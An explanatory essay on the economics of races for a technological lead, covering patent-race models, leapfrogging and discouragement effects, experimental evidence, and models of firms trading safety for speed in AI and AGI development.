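# Commitment and Mechanism Design in Races for a Technological Lead

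## What is a race for a technological lead, and what does it waste?

A race for a technological lead is a contest in which several firms work towards the same technology and being first is worth more than being second. Economists have modelled such contests for more than half a century, mostly as patent races, since a patent rewards whoever finishes first. In the famous case of the telephone, retold in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the same day. Bell won, and few people now remember Gray.

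Races of this kind are fairly common. The economists Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn identified them in patent records. The patent office keeps applications secret for a while, so two firms can file for the same invention without knowing of each other. By their count, published by MIT Sloan, 10% of all patents belong to a race. The share is 16% in computing and 5% in biotechnology.

Real prizes are less lopsided than the winner-takes-all prize that theorists usually assume, in which the first to succeed gets everything. Thompson and Kuhn (2019), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, prefer the term "winner takes more", because the loser typically gets a patent too. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a similar pattern among biologists racing to work out the shape of a protein. The losing team was only 2.6 percent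 less likely to publish, though its paper received 21 percent fewer citations, according to figures in Kellogg Insight (2025).

Racing can bring a technology sooner, but it can also lead firms to pay for work that a rival has already done and to skip precautions. One possible remedy is a rule, announced before the race begins, whose terms depend on how the race goes. Most of the theory behind this idea comes from the economics of innovation, and economists who study AI now use it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), for example, combines patent-race models with recent work on AI and existential risk.

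Suppose two firms want to build the same new battery. Each must find a stable electrolyte and then a way to manufacture the cell. The first to find the electrolyte becomes the *leader*, the firm with fewer steps left, and the other becomes the *laggard*. If the laggard then repeats the leader's experiments, its spending is *duplicated effort*, a term that also covers spending that adds less to joint progress than it costs. If either firm drops its fire tests to save three months, it is *corner-cutting*, which means gaining speed by leaving out safety work.

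Researchers have measured a similar kind of corner-cutting in protein research, where it reduces quality rather than safety. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the most promising structures attracted more competitors, and that teams finished them faster but with lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which is a good reason to think racing caused the lower quality, rather than some difficulty peculiar to promising proteins. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

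Now suppose a public agency pays for the battery research. The agency is the *rule-maker*, the party that sets the terms of the race. Suppose it funds both firms until one has an electrolyte, and from then on funds only that one. This is a *history-dependent rule*, since what a firm receives depends on what has happened so far. But once one firm has the electrolyte, the agency may well prefer to keep funding the laggard as insurance. *Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself now to an action one may later prefer not to take. The agency has some commitment if it has already signed the whole second-stage budget over to whichever firm leads, but very little if it has only announced the rule in a press release.

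A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now if it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year has about an 18 percent chance of a breakthrough within twelve months and waits five years on average. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans in which no firm can gain by changing only its own plan. If both battery firms run night shifts, and each would lose by stopping while the other continued, the night shifts are an equilibrium, even if both firms would be better off if neither ran one.

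### The one-step race

The standard model comes from three papers: *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), a reformulation under the same title (Lee and Wilde, 1980), and *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982). In its simplest form, each firm needs a single breakthrough. Firm i buys a constant hazard rate xᵢ at a cost c(xᵢ), and the first firm to succeed wins a prize worth V. X is the sum of all the firms' rates, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value.

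By date t nobody has succeeded with probability e^(−Xt). At that moment firm i succeeds at rate xᵢ and collects a prize worth e^(−rt)V in today's money. Adding up over all dates gives firm i's expected payoff:

xᵢV/(r + X) − c(xᵢ)

The fraction is the product of two factors. The first, xᵢ/X, is firm i's chance of winning. The second, X/(r + X), is the share of the prize's value that remains after discounting for the wait. When firms are very patient, the second factor is close to one and only the chance of winning matters. As *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out, the race is then equivalent to a Tullock contest, a kind of lottery in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

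Beside the firms stands an imaginary planner who counts everybody's gains and costs. Let V also be what the technology is worth to society. The planner does not care who finds it, so the planner's objective is:

XV/(r + X) − the sum of all firms' costs

The two expressions look alike but lead to different choices of rate. Let R be the rivals' combined rate, so that X = xᵢ + R. If firm i raises its rate slightly, its expected winnings rise by V(r + R)/(r + X)² per unit of increase, while the planner's benefit rises by only Vr/(r + X)². The rivals lose the difference, VR/(r + X)², in expected winnings.

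Suppose the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 0.1, and two firms each work at a rate of 0.2 a year. One firm considers raising its rate to 0.21.

| Effect of the extra speed | Gain to the firm | Gain to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives sooner | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| The prize moves from the rival to this firm | $0.8 million | nothing |
| Total | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |

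So the firm would rationally pay up to $1.2 million for an acceleration worth $0.4 million. The other $0.8 million is a gain to the firm, but it comes from an equal drop in what its rival expects to receive.

The same arithmetic applies to entry. A lone firm working at a rate of 0.2 has expected winnings of $66.7 million. If a second firm joins at the same rate, their combined expected winnings rise to $80 million, or $40 million each. The second firm adds only $13.3 million to the total but expects to collect $40 million. If its laboratory costs $30 million, it will enter, though the planner would prefer that it didn't because the laboratory costs more than the firm adds.

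Loury reached both conclusions in general form. With the number of firms fixed, each invests more than is socially best, and when small laboratories are inefficient, free entry brings in too many firms. He also found that extra rivals make each firm invest less, although the breakthrough still comes earlier on average because more firms are looking for it. Each firm invests less because Loury's firms pay everything at the start, so a new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning without reducing its costs. Lee and Wilde instead let firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. Firm i's payoff is then (xᵢV − c(xᵢ))/(r + X) − F, where c is now spending per year and F is a fixed cost of starting. A new rival shortens the race, which cuts expected costs as well as expected winnings, and each firm responds by working faster.

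Firms still overinvest after this change. Under Lee and Wilde's costs, a faster firm saves its rivals a little money, since they stop paying sooner, but it also ends a race from which they expected to profit.

Reinganum allowed spending to vary over time and included a reward for imitators. She found, as Lee and Wilde had, that with perfect patents each firm puts in more effort when it has more rivals. Raising the imitator's reward slows every firm down. When imitators are rewarded, extra rivals can reduce each firm's effort, as they do in her example of an industry where the innovator and imitators split the market equally.

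The case for "too much racing" depends most on the assumption that the winner's prize equals the technology's value to society. The prize is often smaller, because customers and copiers keep part of the benefit. If the technology is worth W to society and V to the winner, a firm's incentive to speed up is excessive only if W/V is below (r + R)/r, which is three in the example. If a battery were worth four times as much to the public as to its inventor, both firms would work too slowly, whether or not they were racing.

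The direction of the result depends very little on the assumption of constant hazard rates. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, lets each firm choose any probability distribution over breakthrough dates, including "never", at a cost that rises as success by each deadline becomes more likely. The first firm to succeed, at date t, gets a prize of one unit, discounted to e^(−rt). To a firm, a breakthrough at date t is worth e^(−rt) times the chance that no rival has finished by then. The planner starts from the same figure and subtracts the discounted prize that the fastest rival would have earned later anyway, which leaves the value of the time saved.

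Whitmeyer then proves that competing firms are too fast. For every deadline, a firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by then in equilibrium as under the planner. The planner in this comparison must give all firms the same plan, so the theorem covers speed but not how many laboratories there should be. The theorem also assumes that the prize equals the social value.

### When parallel work is waste

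A second laboratory is not wasteful in itself. In the one-step model, the firms' rates of discovery add up because each laboratory has an independent chance of success. But if two battery firms test the same forty compounds in the same order, the second firm's spending adds almost nothing to the chance of a discovery.

Fixed costs are a plainer source of waste, because two firms build two test facilities where one would have served. Loury's version of this is "excess capacity". If a laboratory becomes more productive per dollar up to a certain size, free entry leaves the industry with many laboratories below that size. (Lee and Wilde showed that this finding, too, depends on paying everything at the start.)

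Each added laboratory also saves less time than the one before. If each succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per year, one laboratory needs five years on average, two need two and a half, three need twenty months and four need fifteen. The fourth costs as much as the first but saves only five months. Diminishing returns inside a laboratory, however, are a reason to have several. If doubling one team's rate more than doubles its cost, two teams at the original rate cost less than one team at twice the rate, so the planner wants several. Even then, too many firms can enter. In Loury's model, when returns diminish from the first dollar, every entrant expects some profit however many firms are already competing, so firms keep entering without limit.

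The best defence of parallel work is that the firms may be trying different things. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, quotes the economist Suzanne Scotchmer, who argues that a race can raise the chance of an innovation when inventors have different ideas about how to solve the problem. If each of two independent approaches has a 30 percent chance of working at all, two laboratories on the same approach have at most a 30 percent chance of success, while one laboratory on each raises the chance to 51 percent. The one-step model leaves out this benefit because every firm in it succeeds if it continues long enough. Belleflamme's own test is whether ideas are scarce or common. Where several non-infringing solutions exist, as in much of computing, rivals are less likely to converge on one target.

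Urgency also reduces the waste. Suppose the prize is a vaccine during an epidemic, and delay is so harmful that the discount rate is effectively 1 instead of 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, the second laboratory now expects to collect $14.3 million, of which $11.9 million, or about 83 percent, is new value, compared with a third at the lower rate. When speed matters this much, a planner and a competing firm want nearly the same thing, as long as the firm doesn't sacrifice safety for speed. That tradeoff needs separate models.

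### Four families of rule

In a one-step race, a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that started today, so no firm can ever pull ahead, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out. A history-dependent rule therefore requires a technology with at least two steps. For such a technology, a rule-maker can choose from four broad kinds of rule.

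- Guarantee the leader an advantage. A patent on the electrolyte alone would do this, by giving its finder exclusive rights over the next step. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) gives both sides of the argument: exclusive rights make it less likely that several teams repeat the same discovery, and they also remove competition for the discoveries that follow, which may slow them down.
- Stop the laggards. The funder withdraws its money, or a regulator its permission, from firms that have fallen behind. In the first example above, closing one of the two laboratories gives up $13.3 million of expected value, so it pays only if the laboratory would have cost more than that to run.
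- Pool the work. The leader hands over its results, for a fee or under a prior agreement, and nobody repeats the finished step. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, examined two forms of this in a two-stage race, licensing by the leader and joint ventures that share early research, along with patents on intermediate results.
- Share the winnings. The loser receives part of the prize, which makes taking it from a rival less attractive. Rasmusen gives the general principle, that efficiency usually requires a tax or subsidy on actions that change other people's opportunities. At the rates in the table, a split of 60 to 40 brings a firm's gain from extra speed exactly down to the planner's. An equal split overshoots and leaves the firm with half the planner's incentive.

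## What do firms do once one of them is ahead?

A rule that stops the laggard saves money only if the laggard would otherwise have kept going. When nobody sets rules, the laggard quits as soon as it falls behind in some races and keeps going almost to the end in others.

### Why a tiny lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied a race between two firms whose hazard rates rise with experience, meaning the total time each has spent on research. Each firm either works at a fixed pace or leaves for good, so the one that started first always has more experience. The laggard can still win by luck, but it can never become the more likely winner.

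Suppose the research would be profitable for one firm alone, but two firms would both expect a loss if they kept going until one succeeded. Then the firm that is behind drops out immediately, even if it started only a day later. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after ε, the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

The proof uses *backward induction*, reasoning from what firms would do late in the race back to what they do at the start. Research loses money at first, when the hazard rate is low, and makes money later. At some level of experience, a firm would break even by staying, even against an active rival. If both firms keep working, the leader reaches that level first. From then on it will stay whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, still short of its own break-even point, would lose money by continuing. The laggard would therefore quit at that date. Knowing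 this, it has no reason to spend money in the meantime, so it quits at the start.

This reasoning assumes a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning one that remains an equilibrium after any course of events. This assumption rules out empty threats. If firms could bind themselves in advance, a firm only slightly behind could commit to keep researching no matter what, and the leader would expect a loss and leave instead.

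### When the laggard can overtake

Competition survives if the laggard can *leapfrog*, that is, overtake the leader and become the favourite. In a race with several steps, this can happen through luck. In the battery race, the firm with less experience may happen to find the electrolyte first. Both firms may therefore compete for the first step, even though they would lose money by racing each other all the way to the end.

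After one firm has found the electrolyte, the other must decide whether to continue. Suppose each firm has a constant hazard rate θ on the second step and spends c₂ a year on it. With a prize V and a discount rate r, a firm alone on that step expects M = (θV − c₂)/(r + θ). If the laggard catches up, each firm expects only W = (θV − c₂)/(r + 2θ), since either may finish first. The laggard catches up at a rate μ and spends c₁ a year trying, so it continues only if μW is greater than c₁. Otherwise it quits at once, and the leader's position is worth M. Two firms may therefore compete hard for the first step, because the winner gets M, even though the loser then quits because it could gain only W by catching up.

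Leapfrogging is also possible when firms see their rivals' moves only after a delay. In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period and learns its rival's choice only when the period ends. Taking two steps at once costs more than twice as much as taking one. For example, with a prize of $20 million, a single step might cost $0.2 million and a double step $0.8 million.

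Suppose the leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. If the leader expected the laggard to quit, it would take the cheaper single step, but then the laggard could take a double step, draw level and share the prize. If the laggard expected the leader to take a double step, it would quit, and the leader would have paid for an extra step it didn't need. Both firms therefore randomize. In equilibrium the leader takes the double step 92 percent of the time, the laggard quits 94 percent of the time, and the laggard's expected profit is zero.

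A laggard two steps behind cannot draw level this period, because the leader will take at least one step. The laggard would still be behind at the start of the next period, and being behind is worth nothing, so it quits. The same argument holds at every distance from the finish.

Two level firms both advance two steps per period, provided the finish is not too far away. If they start 16 steps from the end, they spend $12.8 million between them and finish in eight periods. If one of them starts two steps ahead, the other quits, and the leader spends $2.8 million over 14 periods. A firm two steps behind quits even if the prize is bigger. But a bigger prize makes level firms keep up the double pace over a longer stretch of the race, and a firm one step behind also tries to catch up over a longer stretch. When the gap is one step, a bigger prize also makes both firms work harder on average. As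 the delay in observing each other shrinks, so does the lead needed to drive out a rival, until any lead is enough.

A laggard may also gamble. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), each firm can make steady progress or take a risky move that may carry it forward or set it back. The laggard always takes the risky move, even if it is slower on average, because steady progress would leave the gap unchanged. It quits only when it is far behind, and it holds on longer when the prize is larger relative to the costs. If the risky move involved no chance, any lead would again end the race. When the risky move is slightly faster on average than steady progress, the leader also takes it if the laggard is close to quitting, to push the laggard out.

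### How effort depends on the gap

Which firm is ahead depends on how much each values the prize as well as how many steps each has left. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed this with a race in which two firms take turns to spend. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) gives a full account. Suppose firm A values the prize enough to pay for up to 30 tests in a single turn, and firm B enough for up to 20. A needs 28 more tests and B needs 22. B is closer to the finish, but getting there in one turn would cost more than the prize is worth to it, and if it stops partway, A will finish on its next turn. So B spends nothing, and A can proceed at its own pace.

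If both firms can finish in one turn, the first to move wins. Harris and Vickers worked back from these cases to cover every starting position. Under fairly mild conditions, the positions in which the order of moves matters gradually disappear as turns get shorter. In almost every other position, one firm behaves as if it had no rival. Which firm this is depends on how far each has left to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it does research.

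That race involves no luck, but Vickers also solved one that does, in which a firm chooses its hazard rate x for the next step and pays x²/2 per unit of time. The first firm to complete every step wins, and firms do not discount the future. With a prize worth 1, the equilibrium efforts are as follows.

| Steps left: leader | Steps left: laggard | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
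| 1 | 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 |

In this model, a firm's effort equals the rise in its expected payoff from completing its next step. Suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard has two. The leader expects 0.622, so finishing adds 0.378. The laggard expects 0.083. Completing a step would put it in an even race, where each firm expects 0.333, so it gains 0.250. A firm that has fallen behind tries less hard because catching up only leads to an even race in which both firms spend heavily. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. The leader can then reduce its effort too, though by less.

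Level firms have more at stake in the next step, because whoever completes it gets ahead and the other falls behind. The *value of the lead* is the leader's expected payoff minus the laggard's at the moment a lead appears. Solving the equations for two level firms shows that each exerts effort equal to exactly two-thirds of this value. On the last step, the lead is worth the whole prize, so each firm's effort is 0.667. With two steps left, the lead is worth 0.622 − 0.083 = 0.539, so each firm's effort is 0.359. Being closer to the finish also matters, which is why a leader with one step left works slightly harder than level firms with two.

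*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which luck plays a part. In its main model, the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap closes. In a second model, this holds only under certain conditions. Vickers's thesis contains a version of a race where only the gap counts, which he likens to a tug-of-war. In that version, a firm one step behind makes half the effort it would make if level, and a firm two steps behind makes an eighth.

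### What is left for a rule to remove

If laggards quit at once, a rule that removes them changes very little after a lead appears. In the example with double steps, a funder who promises to drop any firm that falls two steps behind is promising something that would happen anyway. The waste comes from tied firms spending $12.8 million to get ahead of each other, so to reduce it, the rule would have to change how they compete for the first lead.

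If laggards keep competing, removing them could save duplicated effort. By Vickers's figures, two firms with two steps left each will spend about 47 percent of the prize between them, roughly three-fifths of it after one has pulled ahead. This overstates the possible saving, because a lone leader that doesn't discount the future could finish very slowly at almost no cost. Removing the laggard also makes the lead more valuable, which gives level firms a reason to compete harder for it.

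### Laggards in the laboratory and in industry

Experiments suggest that laggards keep competing more often than they should. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races among 94 people in Montreal, who earned about $29 each on average. Each person played ten races against randomly chosen opponents. Some races started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four steps. The target was 16 steps, and the prize and costs were those of the double-step example, in an experimental currency. The one change to the rules was that each player got a free extra step whenever both worked in the same round. In equilibrium, a player two or more steps behind should still quit, and the leader should then take single steps.

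The results were broadly as expected, although many laggards did not quit. Players who began as leaders won about 95 percent of the time, and average effort was highest among level players and lowest among laggards.

| Gap in steps | Laggard makes no effort | Laggard takes a double step | Leader takes a double step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

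Because of this persistence, pairs of players in long races that began with a gap of two lost 20 percent of the best payoff they could have earned together. In equilibrium they would have lost nothing. From a level start they lost 27 percent, less than the 38 percent expected in equilibrium, partly because one player often pulled ahead and the competition eased. Play moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the persistence was probably due to inexperience. It is still relevant to firms, which rarely get to repeat the same race as the players did.

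*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, found weaker evidence for the discouragement effect. Leaders did not invest more than laggards unless the laggards were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players invested more near the end, as the model predicts, but investment tended to rise with progress anyway. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

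Races with no fixed end and several prizes look more favourable to leaders. In theory, very small changes in how such a race is set up can decide whether competition lasts or one firm becomes entrenched. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment in which people reacted to these changes much less than theory predicts. In most versions, the races tended towards an entrenched leader. The results fit better with a form of equilibrium in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. A rule-maker should therefore be wary of a rule that works only if firms respond precisely to small differences in reward.

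*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk drive firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after allowing for technological opportunities and access to finance. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants, and rivalry between particular firms may matter less in both cases. That is some reason to think racing caused the pattern. But disk drive makers ran one race after another, and a firm that already sold the best drive had less to gain from replacing it than a laggard did. A laggard halfway through a race for a single prize doesn't have this stronger incentive, so Lerner's result is weaker evidence about what it would do.

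## When does racing make firms cut corners on safety?

A close race makes firms work harder and also gives them a reason to skip safety work. A firm's temptation to do this depends largely on how close its rivals are and how much it would lose if one of them won.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how teams racing to build AI trade safety for speed. The model fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

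A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For firms, e can represent lost money. Suppose success is worth $100 million to a firm, coming second is worth nothing, and a disaster costs it $100 million. Coming second is then halfway between the best outcome and the worst, so e is 0.5. If a disaster cost the firm nothing, e would be 1.

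Suppose also that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of winning. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives:

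s = μ/(en)

Teams take every precaution if μ, the range of their possible capabilities, is at least en, the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, where 1 is full safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. Higher enmity also makes the race more dangerous, because it increases the gain from winning. A larger μ makes the race safer because capabilities differ more, so a small cut in safety is less likely to change the winner.

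The chance of a disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. The table gives this chance when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

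Risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, so if all of them are weak, the winner will have taken large risks. If every team knows every other team's capability as well, the danger comes when the leading teams have similar capabilities.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up in capability by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can draw level only by choosing s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is enmity. It therefore has no reason to compete if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.3 to catch up, and its expected payoff would be 0.3 whether it did so or let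 the leader win. At the same enmity, the leader would take every precaution if its lead were 0.5 or more, and none if it had no lead.

A rule that widens the gap between the leading and trailing firms could therefore make the leader more careful, even if it doesn't reduce duplicated effort. But the model leaves out the stage before any firm is ahead. At that stage, making the lead more valuable gives firms more reason to cut corners to get it.

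Adding teams can also lower the risk rather than raise it. With private knowledge, an enmity of 0.5 and μ equal to 5, the risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Openness also has mixed effects. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which extends the model, finds that teams compete less when they discover that they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover that they are close.

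### Why more firms can mean more danger

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not limit the resources firms can put into safety. In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm must divide limited resources, such as engineers and computing power, between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety work lowers the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, which the economists call "doom", but it delays the system's arrival.

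Suppose an industry has 1,000 engineers. If they all work for one firm, the only benefit of moving an engineer from safety to speed is that the technology arrives sooner. If they are spread over ten firms, the move also improves a firm's chance of beating the other nine, and the firm's safety work matters only if it wins. Each firm therefore puts a larger share of its engineers on speed than the single firm would. The industry moves faster with the same number of engineers, but the winner's system is more likely to cause doom.

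As more firms enter the race, the risk can become so high that even the winner expects to lose. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely, and doom costs every firm $100 billion, whoever causes it. If the chance of doom is 30 percent, the winner's expected payoff is 70 − 30 = $40 billion. If the chance is 60 percent, it is 40 − 60 = −$20 billion. The *critical market size* is the number of firms at which the winner's expected payoff falls to zero.

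Above that size, firms keep racing. When the chance of doom is 60 percent, a firm expects to lose $20 billion if it wins and $60 billion if a rival wins. The expected loss from doom is the same in both cases, so winning is still $40 billion better than losing. Every firm would prefer that nobody finished. But if one firm quits while many others continue, it delays the outcome only slightly and gives up its own chance of the prize. As Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

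This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds the whole industry lets each firm slow down without falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race for AGI with ordinary research, where safety testing can at worst cause a delay, a lost investment or a damaged reputation. In a race for AGI, the tests may determine whether the technology has any value, yet fear of a rival still pushes firms to skip them.

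The number of firms also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it increases the risk when there are more firms than that. A limit on computing power might therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with only two or three firms.

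Consolidation puts the same resources into fewer firms, which then shift some of those resources from speed back to safety. The economists find that it can improve welfare in some environments, though antitrust law may forbid the mergers. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help if it offered a safer route to the technology and led private firms to slow down.

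A commitment device lets a firm bind itself to spend more on safety and move more slowly. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, so they slow down as well, and all the firms can end up better off, including the one that committed. A published promise would probably not be enough, because once the rivals had slowed down, the firm would gain by speeding up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two firms can keep each other to a slower pace without a commitment device.

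The case for having fewer firms depends on how they compete. In a model by Polborn (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All competitors choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels are possible in equilibrium. A merger that still left two or more firms would make that race more dangerous. A regulator should therefore examine how firms in an industry trade safety for speed before approving mergers on safety grounds.

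### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

A firm can also cut corners by selling a finished product before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each have an AI system ready. Each firm can release its system now, or test it first and decide in the next period whether to release it.

A safe system earns a profit in every period, and the firms share that profit if both are in the market. An unsafe system causes harm in its first period on sale, and its maker pays part of the cost of the harm and withdraws the system. Testing detects some or all unsafe systems and never flags a safe one. A firm that releases a safe system early keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters, perhaps because data from its users have improved the product or because customers find it hard to switch.

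The economists also allow for the two systems being similar. Many AI products are built on the same few methods, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. In the extreme case, either both are safe or both are unsafe.

The following table uses their formulas for that extreme case. The market is worth $100 million a period, and an unsafe system that has the market to itself costs its maker $100 million. In the "strong head start" column, each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, and an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market. In the other column, the chance of being unsafe is 60 percent, testing catches three-quarters of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 55 percent of the market.

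| What the firms do | Expected profit, strong head start | Expected profit, weak head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | $17.5 million each | $10 million each |
| Only one releases early | $26 million for that firm, $9 million for the other | $2 million for that firm, $18 million for the other |
| Both wait | $22.5 million each | $6.9 million each |

With a strong head start, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Releasing early earns it $26 million instead of $22.5 million if the rival waits, and $17.5 million instead of $9 million if the rival also releases early. Both therefore release early, and each earns $5 million less than if both had waited. Since testing is perfect in this case, they learn nothing from the early release that they would not have learned from testing.

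Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. With perfect testing, it happens when the expected value of a head start exceeds the expected first-period loss from releasing alone. Here, a firm that releases alone expects to lose $10 million in the first period. Its head start is worth 30 percent of the market, or $30 million, but only if both systems prove safe, which has a 45 percent chance. The head start's expected value is therefore $13.5 million, more than the $10 million loss, so both firms release.

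If an early firm kept only 70 percent of the market, the head start would be worth $9 million. Both firms might then wait, or both might release out of what the economists call "fear of missing out". When both release, they share the first-period loss, so each expects to lose $5 million, which is less than the head start is worth. At 60 percent, the head start would be worth only $4.5 million, and both firms would wait.

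Similarity between the two systems makes premature release more likely. If their risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 45 percent to about 20 percent. A firm that released early would then be less likely to face a rival later, so an 80 percent share would be worth only about $6 million more than an equal split.

With a weak head start, competition instead makes the firms slower than they would be if they coordinated. If one firm releases early, the other learns whether its own system is safe without taking the risk itself, and expects $18 million. The firm that released first expects only $2 million. Each therefore waits for the other to go first, and they earn $6.9 million each, though they would have earned $10 million each by releasing together.

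Whether firms release prematurely or wait too long depends partly on the level of risk. When the two periods count equally and liability equals the profit from a safe system, moderate risk tends to lead to premature release, while higher risk tends to lead to too much waiting. Above about 73 percent risk, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. A stronger head start pushes firms towards premature release if the risk is below two-thirds.

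"Too much waiting" here means too much for the firms' joint profits. If an unsafe system would do enough harm to the public, and later periods do not count for much more than the present, society is better off when both firms wait. A firm's wish to let its rival go first then benefits the public. But a firm can learn from its rival's mistake only if the damage is visible and limited. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and end the harm. Other firms can learn from a battery fire, but the kind of catastrophe in the AGI model might leave no survivors to learn from it.

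Choi and colleagues recommend making firms liable for more of the harm they cause and reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download. They also see a case for direct regulation, since fear of missing out can cause premature release even when the head start is modest. A history-dependent rule that gave extra market share to whoever released first would make premature release more likely. A rule-maker that wants to reward a leader without encouraging haste would do better to tie the reward to passing a safety test.

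### Evidence from protein research

Firms rarely disclose which tests they skip, so it helps to look at a field where outsiders can judge the quality of the work. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, scientists usually grow a crystal of it, pass X-rays through the crystal, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive gained nearly 129,000 structures found this way between 1971 and 2018, which Hill and Stein narrowed down to 20,434 new discoveries.

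Their quality index combines three scores: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientists set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bond angles look implausible. The archive calculates or verifies all three, so a team cannot exaggerate the quality of its work. The index also measures how well a team did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

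Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if they worked on identical or very similar proteins and the loser had already submitted its structure when the winner's became public. This definition includes only races that lasted almost to the end, about 8 percent of projects, and is an imperfect guide to how much competition the scientists expected. For their main comparison, they therefore predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only information available beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this "potential" with proteins at the 10th.

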